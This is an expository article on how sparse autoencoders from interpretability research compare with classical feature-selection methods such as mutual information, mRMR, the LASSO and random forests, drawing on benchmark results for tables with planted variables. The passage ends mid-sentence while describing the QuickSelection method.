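# Sparse autoencoders and classical feature selection: which finds the relevant variables, and what the extra computation buys

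## Selecting variables and learning latents: what is being compared

Feature selection means choosing a small subset of measured variables that carries the information about some outcome. A biologist with expression levels for thousands of genes wants the few that separate cancer patients from healthy people. An email provider wants the words that mark spam. The simplest methods compute a score for each variable and rank the variables by score.

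A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that comes from interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers train it on the internal numbers of another network, usually a large language model, hoping to break those numbers into parts that a person can name. Like classical feature selection, it gives the analyst a short list and a claim that the things on it matter. The SAE takes far more computation, and whether that is worthwhile depends a good deal on what the analyst wants the list for.

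The word "feature" has different meanings in feature selection and interpretability research. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) use "variable" for a raw input and "feature" for a quantity built from raw inputs, though they use the words interchangeably where the distinction doesn't matter. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and often also for the SAE unit that is supposed to track it. "Latent" is a less ambiguous name for that unit. A property that a person can name, such as "mentions a living room", is a concept.

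### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

People select variables to predict better, to predict with fewer resources, or to understand the process behind the data, and these aims can conflict. A set of genes that predicts a disease well may leave out a relevant gene because another gene in the set carries the same information, but someone who wants to know what drives the disease would want both. Data can also be scarce. Guyon and Elisseeff describe gene studies with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and fewer than 100 patients, where some genes will match the diagnosis by chance.

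Filters score variables before anyone trains a predictor. The most familiar score is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of a variable with the outcome divided by the product of their standard deviations. It detects only straight-line relations. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the value $x$ and the outcome $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are their separate probabilities. If the variable and the outcome are independent, the fraction equals 1 for every $x$ and $y$, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. An analyst can estimate the probabilities by counting when there are only a few discrete values. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums, and the densities inside them are hard to estimate.

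Ranking variables one by one tends to fill the list with near-copies. Zhao, Anand and Wang (2019), in *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods*, repeat a common observation in the field that the m features that are best individually need not be the best set of m. The method they discuss, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), goes back to Peng and colleagues in 2005. It scores each variable by its mutual information with the outcome minus its average mutual information with the variables already listed, and adds the highest-scoring variable at each step. Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, use the same trade-off to score a whole subset, and point out that finding the exact best subset is a hard discrete search.

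Even mRMR scores relevance one variable at a time, so it can miss variables that are informative only in combination. Suppose the data form four equal clumps at the corners of a unit square, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of the two coordinates is 1. The coordinates together determine the outcome, but neither is informative alone, so scoring them separately gives no basis for keeping either.

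Wrappers get around this by training a predictor on a subset of variables, measuring how well it does, and trying another subset. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, so in practice people search greedily. Forward selection adds one variable at a time, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes one at a time. Greedy search can keep the amount of computation manageable, but each trial still requires training a model. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) left wrappers out of their comparison in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* because they found that wrappers required too much computation for deep networks.

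Embedded methods do the selecting while the predictor trains. The classic is the LASSO, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed as a change to ordinary linear regression. Put the variables on a common scale, centre the outcome, and solve

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for example $i$, $x_{ij}$ is that example's value on variable $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight on the variable. The first term rewards a good fit. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the weights at a rate $\lambda$. Tibshirani wrote it as a cap on the total size, which comes to the same thing.

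This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero because the region of weights allowed under the cap has corners. With two variables, that region is a diamond. The best permitted fit is where the elliptical contours of the fitting error first touch the diamond, often at a corner, where one weight is zero. Ridge regression, an older method, caps the sum of squares, which gives a disc. A disc has no corners, so ridge regression shrinks weights without dropping variables. When the variables are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the LASSO moves each ordinary least-squares weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The remaining variables can then be ranked by the size of their weights.

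Random forests offer a different embedded score. A forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. In *Random Forests*, Breiman measures a variable's importance by shuffling its values among the examples left out of each tree's training data and recording how much the error rises. Another common version, which Cherepanova and colleagues use, adds up how much purer the groups become each time a tree splits on the variable. Breiman warns that the shuffling score rates two identical variables as equally important, because the trees use each about as often, even though the second adds nothing to a predictor that already includes the first. The top-ranked variables therefore may not make a good subset.

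### Why a model's activations resist this

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each activation has 768 coordinates. We can put the activations in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, then add a column recording whether the text is about sport. This table has the same form as the data in the gene problem, so any of the methods above will run on it.

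The trouble is that the columns may be the wrong candidates. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), treat a network's concepts as directions in activation space, and define superposition as the case where the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea out as

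$$z=\sum_{i} c_i\,d_i$$

where $z$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $c_i$ is how strongly the concept is present, which for most concepts on most inputs is zero. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the room grows exponentially. The cost is interference, since each concept now leaks a little into the readings of others. The network can live with that as long as few concepts are present at once, and few usually are: a recipe for sourdough is seldom also about maritime law.

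Under superposition, a single coordinate carries parts of many concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A selector can rank that neuron but can't separate out its response to Korean text, because that response is not its own column in the table.

Superposition is a problem for methods that pick single coordinates, but a linear classifier fitted to all 768 coordinates can still learn a concept's direction well from labelled examples. The difference of means takes even less computation. It subtracts the average activation of texts that lack the concept from the average activation of texts that have it. The result is a direction, and projecting an activation onto it gives a new variable. Classical statistics therefore offers a strong alternative to SAEs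 that isn't strictly a selector, and showing that an SAE beats single coordinates doesn't show that it beats classical methods in general.

It is also uncertain how well real models fit this picture. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they write that it is very unclear what generalizes to real ones. A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that in trained language models some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts span several dimensions. An SAE that assigns one direction to each latent would describe such cases badly, but nobody has established how common they are.

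### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes in an activation $z$ with $d$ coordinates, turns it into a longer list of $m$ numbers, and tries to rebuild $z$ from the list. In the notation of Shu and colleagues, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat z=h\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

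The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset (the bias), and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the resulting code $h$ are the latents. Each latent has a row in the decoder matrix, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder sums these directions, each multiplied by its latent. Together, the directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has coordinates. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, use 16,896 latents for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small.

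The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is $\alpha$ times the sum of the latent values in the code. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input and learn nothing useful. ReLU alone would leave many small positive values in the code, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. L0, the average number of non-zero latents per input, measures how sparse the code is.

This is the LASSO's penalty, applied to latent activations instead of regression weights. The LASSO finds one set of weights for a whole dataset, so a variable with weight zero is excluded for every example. An SAE computes a new sparse code for each token, so a latent that is inactive on one sentence may be the main one on the next. An SAE also trains without labels, so its loss has no $y$ and cannot favour the latents relevant to cancer or spam over the rest.

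The penalty also shrinks the latents, just as the LASSO shrinks coefficients. Suppose an input contains one concept at strength 1 and the dictionary has the right direction at unit length. A latent of size $h$ then gives a loss of $(1-h)^2+\alpha h$, which is smallest at $h=1-\alpha/2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the latent is 0.95 instead of 1. Newer designs aim to reduce this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the others to zero. A gated SAE uses one calculation to determine which latents are on and another to determine how strong they are.

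The same arithmetic shows which concepts an SAE can miss. If a concept of strength $s$ appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs, along a direction that nothing else uses, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p(s-\alpha/2)^2$ when $s$ is above $\alpha/2$. Below that, the best activation is zero and the latent doesn't lower the loss. When latents are scarce, they therefore go to common, strong concepts over rare, faint ones, even if someone cares more about the rare, faint ones. A selector given labels for a faint concept would select variables for that concept directly.

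An SAE builds candidate variables, and a second step must still choose among them for any particular question. That step is usually statistical, such as ranking the latents by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without a concept, or fitting a LASSO on them. Guyon and Elisseeff had already distinguished in 2003 between constructing features to rebuild the data and constructing them to predict an outcome. They also saw reasons to construct features without labels even when the final task has them, since unlabelled data are often more plentiful and the unsupervised approach is less prone to overfitting. Comparing SAEs with feature selection therefore often means comparing two sets of candidates, with much the same statistical methods used to choose from each.

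### Three concepts in two dimensions

A case small enough to check by hand shows most of this. Suppose a network represents three concepts in two coordinates, along the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, 0.866) and (−1/2, −0.866). These vectors have length 1 and are spaced 120 degrees apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this triangle among other arrangements. Assume at first that each input contains exactly one concept, at strength 1, and that the three are equally common.

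The second coordinate is 0 for concept 1, 0.866 for concept 2 and −0.866 for concept 3. Its correlation is 0.866 with the label "concept 2" and −0.866 with the label "concept 3", while the first coordinate's correlation with either label is only −0.5. Mutual information does not depend on sign. Between the second coordinate and either label it is 0.918 bits, which is all the information the label contains. A filter therefore ranks the second coordinate first for both concept 2 and concept 3.

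The second coordinate is still useful. It is positive for concept 2 and negative for concept 3, so someone who knows this can detect either concept from one number. But when both concepts are present, their contributions cancel. The activation is then (−1, 0), and the second coordinate is 0, as it is for concept 1 alone.

If we label the inputs that contain concept 2, we can estimate its direction by taking the difference of means. The average with the concept is (−0.5, 0.866). The average without it is halfway between the other two arrows, at (0.25, −0.433). The difference is (−0.75, 1.299), which is one and a half times the direction of concept 2. This method recovers the direction exactly, but the other two concepts would each need their own labels. The result is exact partly because concepts 1 and 3 are equally common. If concept 1 were three times as common as concept 3, the average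 without concept 2 would be closer to concept 1, and the estimated direction would be about 16 degrees off.

Finally, suppose an SAE has three latents whose encoder weights are the three directions, with no biases. Each latent takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction and sets negative results to zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2.

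| Concepts present | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present at a time, the latents separate the concepts perfectly, and the same correlation filter now gives latent 2 a score of 1 for concept 2. When two are present, the correct two latents respond and the third stays at zero, but the responses are at half strength because each concept lowers the other's reading by 1/2. Doubling the decoder's directions would correct the pairs but distort the single concepts. When all three are present, the arrows sum to zero and no method could recover the concepts from the activation, so superposition works only while concepts are sparse.

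Better encoder weights would not fix the half-strength readings. Latent 1 must have the same value whether concept 1 appears alone or with concept 2, so its weights must have a dot product of zero with concept 2's direction, and likewise with concept 3's. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both directions, and a latent with zero weights responds to nothing. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. A program that finds the smallest non-negative code that exactly rebuilds each input would return 1, 1 and 0 for the first pair, but it has to solve a new optimization problem for every input. An SAE avoids this step.

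The example favours the SAE in one respect, because its latents already have the right directions. A trained SAE has to learn these directions from unlabelled activations, and its latents have no labels to identify what they represent.

### What "more reliable" could mean

Claims that one method is more reliable than another run together at least four properties.

The simplest test is to build data in which only certain variables determine the outcome, then check which variables a method returns. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, generate a table with informative variables, linear and non-linear combinations of them, and irrelevant variables, so they know the status of every column. Such a test is clean, but it covers only the kinds of relation its designer included. It is hard to run on a language model because nobody has the true list of concepts.

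A separate goal is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. This matters most when there are many candidates. If none of 60,000 genes were related to a disease, testing each gene at the usual 5% level would still select about 3,000 of them. One simple safeguard is to add decoys, which are columns of random numbers or shuffled copies of real columns, and discard any variable that ranks no higher than they do. Knockoffs are a more carefully constructed kind of artificial control. A method can keep its FDR low by selecting almost nothing, so a low FDR means little without a count of what the method found.

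The methods also differ in how stable their results are. Tibshirani criticized best-subset selection as unstable because small changes in the data can produce a very different model. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a remedy, which is to repeat the selection on many resamples and see which variables are selected repeatedly. Computing a correlation twice on the same data gives the same number, but an SAE starts from random weights, so a second training run on identical data can produce different latents. The candidates then differ before any selection begins. Stability doesn't prove that a result is correct, since a biased method can make the same error every time.

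The remaining property is how well the selected variables or latents work on new data. The analyst sets some examples aside, selects and trains on the rest, and measures performance on the held-out examples. The selection has to use only the training examples, or the held-out ones will influence it and no longer count as new data. Cherepanova and colleagues evaluate selection methods this way, by measuring how well neural networks perform on the chosen variables. Held-out examples from the same source are an easier test than examples from a new source, where a shortcut that worked before may stop working.

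A selector can easily have one of these properties without the others. If two columns are identical and a selector picks one at random, it predicts well on new data but picks a different column on half its reruns. Whether it has recovered the known answer depends on whether the evaluation requires one column or both.

An SAE requires some work only once, before anyone asks about a particular outcome, and more work for each new outcome. The one-time work is running the language model over a large body of text to collect activations and then training the dictionary. Each new outcome requires labelled examples, a pass of those examples through the model and the encoder, a ranking of the latents, and a check that the top latent is what it seems. A filter or a difference of means requires almost no one-time work, but it still needs labels for every outcome. Many SAE users skip the one-time work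 by downloading a dictionary that somebody else trained.

Training an SAE saves computation overall only if the SAE needs less computation per question than the alternative and is used for enough questions. If it needs as much or more per question, it is justified only by better answers, or by answers to questions for which nobody has labels.

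## Finding planted variables among decoys

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) ran 20 selection methods on tables in which only certain columns determine the outcome, in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*. A few were classical, such as mRMR and random forests. The rest were neural networks that select variables as they train, or procedures for finding which inputs a trained network depends on. None was an SAE, because all of them choose among columns the table already has. But the argument for spending extra computation on the neural methods is similar to the one for SAEs, which is that a network might learn relations that a simple score misses.

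### Five tables with known answers

Every table has 1,000 rows and a yes-or-no outcome. In four of the five, the columns contain random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the rows are positive. Each of these four gains decoys in steps that roughly double its width, until it has 2,048 columns.

RING has two planted variables. A row is positive if the point they define lies in a ring around the centre of the unit square:

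$$\Big|\sqrt{(x_0-0.5)^2+(x_1-0.5)^2}-0.35\Big|\le 0.1151$$

XOR also has two. A row is positive if its point lies in the upper left or lower right quarter of the square:

$$(x_0-0.5)(0.5-x_1)\ge 0$$

This is the earlier example of four clumps at the corners of a square, with the clumps spread out until they fill it.

RING+XOR has four planted variables, and a row is positive if it satisfies a ring rule on the first two or an XOR rule on the other two. RING+XOR+SUM adds two more, and a row is also positive if their sum plus random noise is high enough. The fifth table, DAG, comes from a graph of causes and effects. Seven of its variables cause the outcome, and another 74 only correlate with it, for instance because they share a cause.

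If a table has two planted variables, the score is the share of a method's two highest-ranked variables that are planted. Passemiers and colleagues averaged this score over all the table widths, from no decoys up to 2,048 columns. They shuffled the columns before each run so that their order couldn't help a method.

### What a single column reveals

In the RING table, the first coordinate is informative about the outcome even without the second. A row whose first coordinate is 0.5, the centre, has a 46% chance of being positive. At 0.26 or 0.74 the chance is about 80%, and below 0.03 or above 0.97 it is zero, because the ring doesn't reach that far. This pattern is symmetric about 0.5, so the Pearson correlation is zero, but the mutual information is about 0.13 bits, out of the outcome's 1 bit.

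XOR is different. If the first coordinate is 0.3, the row is positive exactly when the second is at least 0.5, which happens half the time. If the first coordinate is 0.9, the row is positive exactly when the second is at most 0.5, which also happens half the time. Whatever the first coordinate is, the odds stay even, so it carries no information by itself. With both coordinates, the outcome is certain:

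$$I(X_0;Y)=I(X_1;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_0,X_1;Y)=1\ \text{bit}$$

A real filter has to estimate these quantities from 1,000 rows. The mRMR program in the benchmark did this by cutting each column into 20 bins and counting the rows in each. With that many bins, a decoy scores about 0.014 bits on average by chance, and the highest-scoring of 2,046 decoys scores about 0.03. A RING variable scores far above that, but an XOR variable's score falls within the range of the decoys' scores.

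XOR is still a common test for this reason. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) uses it with irrelevant columns added, and *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) includes a similar table in which variables matter only through their products.

### Which methods found the planted variables

People often use gradient attribution, the most popular way to measure how important each input is to a network, to select variables, though that was never its main purpose. They train an ordinary network, compute how fast its output changes with each input on each held-out row, and average the absolute values over the rows to get one score per variable. The benchmark included several variants, one of which multiplies each gradient by the input's value.

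The table below gives the percentage of planted variables that a selection of the methods found. For DAG, it counts only the seven causes.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 14.3 |
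| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Input × gradient | 34.1 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.7 | 14.3 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0 |
| Concrete autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| Random order (calculated) | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

A random order scores as high as 18% because the narrowest tables contain no decoys, so any order gets them right. Low scores therefore overstate how well a method finds the relevant variables. A method that ranked RING perfectly in tables of up to eight columns and guessed on wider ones would average 30%, and the benchmark's ten attribution methods scored between 29.5% and 34.1%. FSNet and the concrete autoencoder did about as well as guessing. FSNet trains a layer to pick a few inputs for a classifier, and the concrete autoencoder learns to choose columns from which it can rebuild the others.

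Random forests and mRMR found both RING variables at every width. On XOR, forests have trouble finding the first useful split. A tree grows by taking the split that most improves the purity of the groups, but splitting either XOR variable at its middle leaves both groups half positive. Once a tree has split on one of them by chance, the other becomes informative. Chance splits like this are common in a narrow table but rare in a wide one. Passemiers and colleagues note that looking one split ahead would solve the problem, so the cause is the greedy way the software grows trees.

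LassoNet averaged 81.8% on XOR because it found both variables at all nine widths up to 512 columns, but neither at 1,024 or 2,048. Relief, which is not a neural method, came second. It compares each row with its nearest neighbour in the same class and its nearest neighbour in the other class, and favours variables that differ more between the classes. Because it uses distances across all the columns, it can detect a joint effect, but the distances become less informative as decoys are added. By 256 columns, two rows from the same XOR class were about as far apart as two rows from different classes.

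The combined tables are easier for filters than their names imply, which may explain why mRMR did surprisingly well on them even though it can't detect XOR. In RING+XOR, the product in the XOR rule must reach 0.0337 instead of 0, which keeps the number of positives balanced. With this threshold, a row whose third variable is close to 0.5 can't satisfy the rule, while a row whose third variable is near 0 or 1 satisfies it 43% of the time. Each XOR variable therefore carries some information by itself, so only the plain XOR table tests for a pure interaction.

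No method did well on DAG. Most ranked one of the seven causes in their top seven, and the best, which used the same forests but calculated importance differently, ranked two. These methods select for variables that help predict the outcome, which include variables that only share a cause with it.

### Why networks fitted the noise

A network with a hidden layer can easily represent XOR, so an inability to represent it doesn't explain the network's weakness in wide tables. Passemiers and colleagues trained their standard network on tables containing only decoys, with labels unrelated to any column, and turned off early stopping. With 64 columns, the network fitted all 1,000 labels.

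The network was small, with two hidden layers of 16 units, but each extra column adds 16 weights, so it has 1,329 weights with 64 columns and 33,073 with 2,048. With that many weights, training can usually find some combination of random columns that separates the positives from the negatives. A linear classifier on 64 columns has only 65 weights and can't fit arbitrary labels on 1,000 rows. When a network has used decoys to memorize its training rows, attribution picks out those decoys. The attribution may be accurate even though the network has learned nothing useful. On RING, every predictor in the benchmark except the random forest was close to guessing once the table had more than 32 columns.

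LassoNet was an exception on the pure noise. It predicts with

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}x+f_W(x)\big)$$

where $f_W$ is an ordinary network, $\theta^{\top}x$ is a weighted sum that runs straight from the inputs to the output, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a prediction. The direct route is called a skip connection, and it also works as a gate. A variable can enter the hidden layers only if its weight in $\theta$ is non-zero. A LASSO-style penalty that drives this weight to zero therefore removes the variable from the whole model. An XOR variable has no straight-line effect for $\theta$ to capture, but training still has a reason to keep its weight above zero, since closing the gate would cut the variable off from $f_W$ too.

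LassoNet did not fit the training labels when given only decoys, even with 2,048 columns. Passemiers and colleagues think this is probably because of its internal cross-validation. LassoNet decides how many variables to keep by measuring the error on rows left out of training, and a rule memorized from noise fails on those rows. LassoNet scored higher on RING+XOR+SUM than on RING+XOR, which they credit to its skip connection. Two of the planted variables in RING+XOR+SUM have an additive effect that this direct route can pick up. About a quarter of the increase would have happened by chance, because RING+XOR+SUM has more planted variables to find.

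To check whether bad settings explained the other networks' poor results, the experimenters ran an automated search of up to 12 hours per dataset, on tables with 128 and with 2,048 columns. The search could change the number and size of the layers, the learning rate, the optimizer and several defences against overfitting. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After tuning, the AUC was still only 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR. The best settings also differed from one dataset to the next, so the search didn't produce settings that others could reuse.

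### Eleven seconds or fourteen hours

Planted tables are artificial, so Passemiers and colleagues also ran the methods on 11 real or standard benchmark datasets, including handwritten digits, spoken letters and a drug-discovery table with 100,000 columns and 800 rows. Most of these datasets have no list of true variables, so the researchers trained a random forest on a fixed number of each method's top-ranked variables and ranked the methods by how well their forests predicted.

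| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 11 | 6.3 |
| LassoNet | 6,843 | 7.2 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 7.5 |
| Mutual information | 148 | 9.8 |
| mRMR | 9,423 | 14.4 |
| FSNet | 49,884 | 15.5 |
| Concrete autoencoder | 2,908 | 15.8 |

LassoNet took over 600 times as long as the random forest and came a close second. FSNet took nearly 14 hours on average and came second to last. FSNet was slow partly because the experimenters tied the size of one of its layers to the number of variables they wanted, which was 50,000 for the drug table. Neural methods were not always slower than classical ones. Input × gradient needs only one trained network and took 19 seconds, while mRMR, a classical method, took longer than LassoNet.

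I would not lean hard on these ranks, is what a careful reader should conclude from the scores behind them.

On the digit-recognition dataset GISETTE, every method scored 0.994 or 0.995. A method that ran for more than three days on a dataset received the lowest rank there, which happened to mRMR on two of the eleven datasets. The classifier used for scoring was also a random forest, which may favour variables that a forest chose.

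The comparison also has no random-selection baseline, and later work suggests that it needed one. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) found that on MADELON, one of the 11 datasets, a forest trained on a small random subset of columns came within 5% of one trained on all columns, though this did not hold on two others, DEXTER and DOROTHEA. *Worse than Random* (2026) reports that, on a collection of datasets that overlaps with the 11, established selectors that work without labels do not necessarily beat random selection.

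Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that their samples and networks were small and that they mostly used one set of settings, as a practitioner without much time might. They left out remedies such as averaging over many training runs or removing variables in stages, because these would have multiplied the computation. They suggest that designers of neural selectors use simple statistics such as mutual information to guide training. *MAFS* (2026) does something close to this by combining filter scores with an attention network. It reports better coverage and stability than either filters or earlier neural selectors on simulated and gene data.

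### When the ranking changes

The benchmark shows the state of the field in 2024, but its methods are older. A first version, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, came out in 2023, and LassoNet, the newest neural selector in it, dates from 2021. Later studies used different sample sizes, relations and decoys, and the methods ranked differently.

LassoNet beat forests on pure interactions, but only up to 512 columns with 1,000 rows. Above that, the data still contain enough information to find the XOR pair. A table with 2,048 columns has about 2.1 million pairs. If each column is split at its middle, the true pair has a mutual information of 1 bit with the outcome, while the highest-scoring wrong pair reaches about 0.03 by chance. A filter that scored every pair would therefore find the true one, and each score requires only counting. The benchmark included no such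 filter. Scoring every pair becomes impractical as tables grow, since 350,000 genetic variants form 61 billion pairs, and interactions among three or more variables involve far more combinations.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, look for interactions without training a network to do the selecting. In the simplest case, where the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, their method estimates a matrix with one entry for every pair of variables:

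$$A_{jk}=\mathbb E\big[y\,(x_jx_k-\delta_{jk})\big]=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right]$$

Here $G$ is the unknown function that links the relevant variables to the outcome $y$, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The second equality, a form of Stein's formula, expresses the average curvature of $G$ as an average that can be computed from the data without knowing $G$. The matrix row for an irrelevant variable is all zeros. The method takes the leading eigenvectors of the matrix, which are the directions of strongest curvature, and keeps the variables with large entries in them.

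If $G=x_1x_2$, a smooth analogue of XOR, then $A_{12}=1$ and the diagonal is zero, so the method finds both variables. But if $G=x_1$, the whole matrix is zero, and the method misses a linear effect that the LASSO would easily find.

Du and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers exactly the right variables with high probability once the number of rows is on the order of the square of the number of columns, which is a lot of rows for a gene study. For wide tables, they add a screening step that keeps only variables with large diagonal entries. The number of rows needed then grows only with the number of relevant variables times the logarithm of the number of columns. This step saves data by judging variables one at a time, so the guarantee assumes that every relevant variable shows curvature by itself. When $G=x_1x_2$, the diagonal is zero and the screening step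 can drop both variables.

In the simulations, five variables affected the outcome through squares, fourth powers, exponentials and, in one case, products. The LASSO did worst throughout, as expected, since a symmetric curve such as a square has no linear correlation with its variable. LassoNet was nearly perfect on plain squares but got worse on the other functions as columns were added. Another neural selector, Deep Feature Selection (DFS), improved greatly with more rows, but both it and LassoNet deteriorated quickly once columns outnumbered rows. The new method deteriorated less, and ran about three times as fast as DFS and more than ten times as fast as LassoNet. The other methods used default settings, and the simulations didn't include random forests or mRMR, so the results don't show how the new method would have placed in the 2024 benchmark.

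In the same paper, Du and colleagues applied the four methods to real data on 377 genetic variants from 755 people in an Alzheimer's study. Three methods selected 24 variants each and the LASSO selected 27. Two random lists of 24 would share about 1.5 variants on average. The new method's list shared two with LassoNet's, two with DFS's and none with the LASSO's. Du and colleagues found published links to brain disorders for several of their selected genes, but with so little agreement between the lists, it is hard to say which list to believe.

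Sample size matters at least as much as the choice of method. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, simulated 26,000 genes or 350,000 genetic variants, with 1,000 or 5,000 samples. They planted 20, 100 or 500 causal variables and linked them to the outcome in seven ways, from linear effects to interactions. Two neural selectors missing from the 2024 benchmark, GRACES and EAR-FS, did best overall on both the simulations and real disease data. *Biobjective gradient descent for feature selection* describes GRACES as a network that uses relations between samples and repeatedly switches off random parts of itself. EAR-FS weights the variables with an attention mechanism, and was nearly as accurate as GRACES with much less computation.

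Classical methods remained competitive when few variables mattered and their effects were nearly linear. Attribution methods again selected variables poorly, and Meng and colleagues recommend them mainly for inspecting a model. Computing demands also limited the comparison, since three attribution methods were too slow to run on the 350,000 variants and GRACES could rank only some of the variants. The supplementary results compare the neural methods with the LASSO but not with random forests, so they don't overturn the lead random forests had in 2024. They show that a neural selector designed for wide tables can beat both older neural selectors and a linear one.

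Simple methods still did well on data from a few hundred patients or fewer. *When complexity does not pay* (Njume, Petracci and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 selection strategies on Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer and progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer brain disease. Fifteen ranked the variables directly and twelve merged rankings from other strategies. The merged rankings were the most reliable, with t-tests, the LASSO and random forests close behind. Rankings from two specialized deep networks, MORE and MOGONET, gave weaker and less stable predictions. They also matched fewer of the genes and molecules listed in disease databases, although those databases are biased towards what researchers have already studied.

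Small samples seem to cause much of the trouble. Only 97 people in the palsy data had all three types of measurement. On these, without any selection, MOGONET scored 0.29 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a plain small neural network scored 0.98, so the problem was not neural networks in general. Njume and colleagues say that the deep models may do better with larger cohorts. Their setup also favoured simple selectors, because before any ranking they cut each type of data to 200 variables, partly with a test that compares each variable's average in patients and controls. Variables like those in RING and XOR have the same average in both classes, so this step would probably have discarded them before a neural selector was applied.

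The kind of decoy matters as well as the number. Cherepanova and colleagues added decoy columns to real tables, using either corrupted copies of useful columns or second-order terms built from them. Both kinds carry information about the outcome, so outperforming random noise is not enough reason to keep a column. Their proposed method, which trains a neural network with a LASSO-like penalty on its gradients with respect to its inputs, outperformed classical selectors on both problems. They evaluated the selected columns with a neural network, whereas the 2024 benchmark used a random forest on the real data, and a random forest ranked first among the selectors.

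## Autoencoders that choose the columns of a table

The concrete autoencoder, which did little better than guessing on the planted tables, is one of several neural selectors that train without labels. Each is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and each selects a few of the table's existing columns. The idea is that a column must be informative if a network can rebuild much of the table from it. The comparisons with classical methods mostly date from 2019 to 2024, so they only cover methods available then.

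### QuickSelection and its few connections

*Quick and Robust Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues, 2020) introduces QuickSelection, a feature selector designed to run on an ordinary processor. It uses a denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The network learns to reconstruct each row from a copy with random noise added, and the loss is the squared difference between its output and the clean row. Without the noise, a network with more hidden units than columns could learn to simply copy every column.

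In a standard network, every input connects to every hidden unit. QuickSelection starts with a small random set of connections, in which the chance that a given input connects to a given hidden unit is

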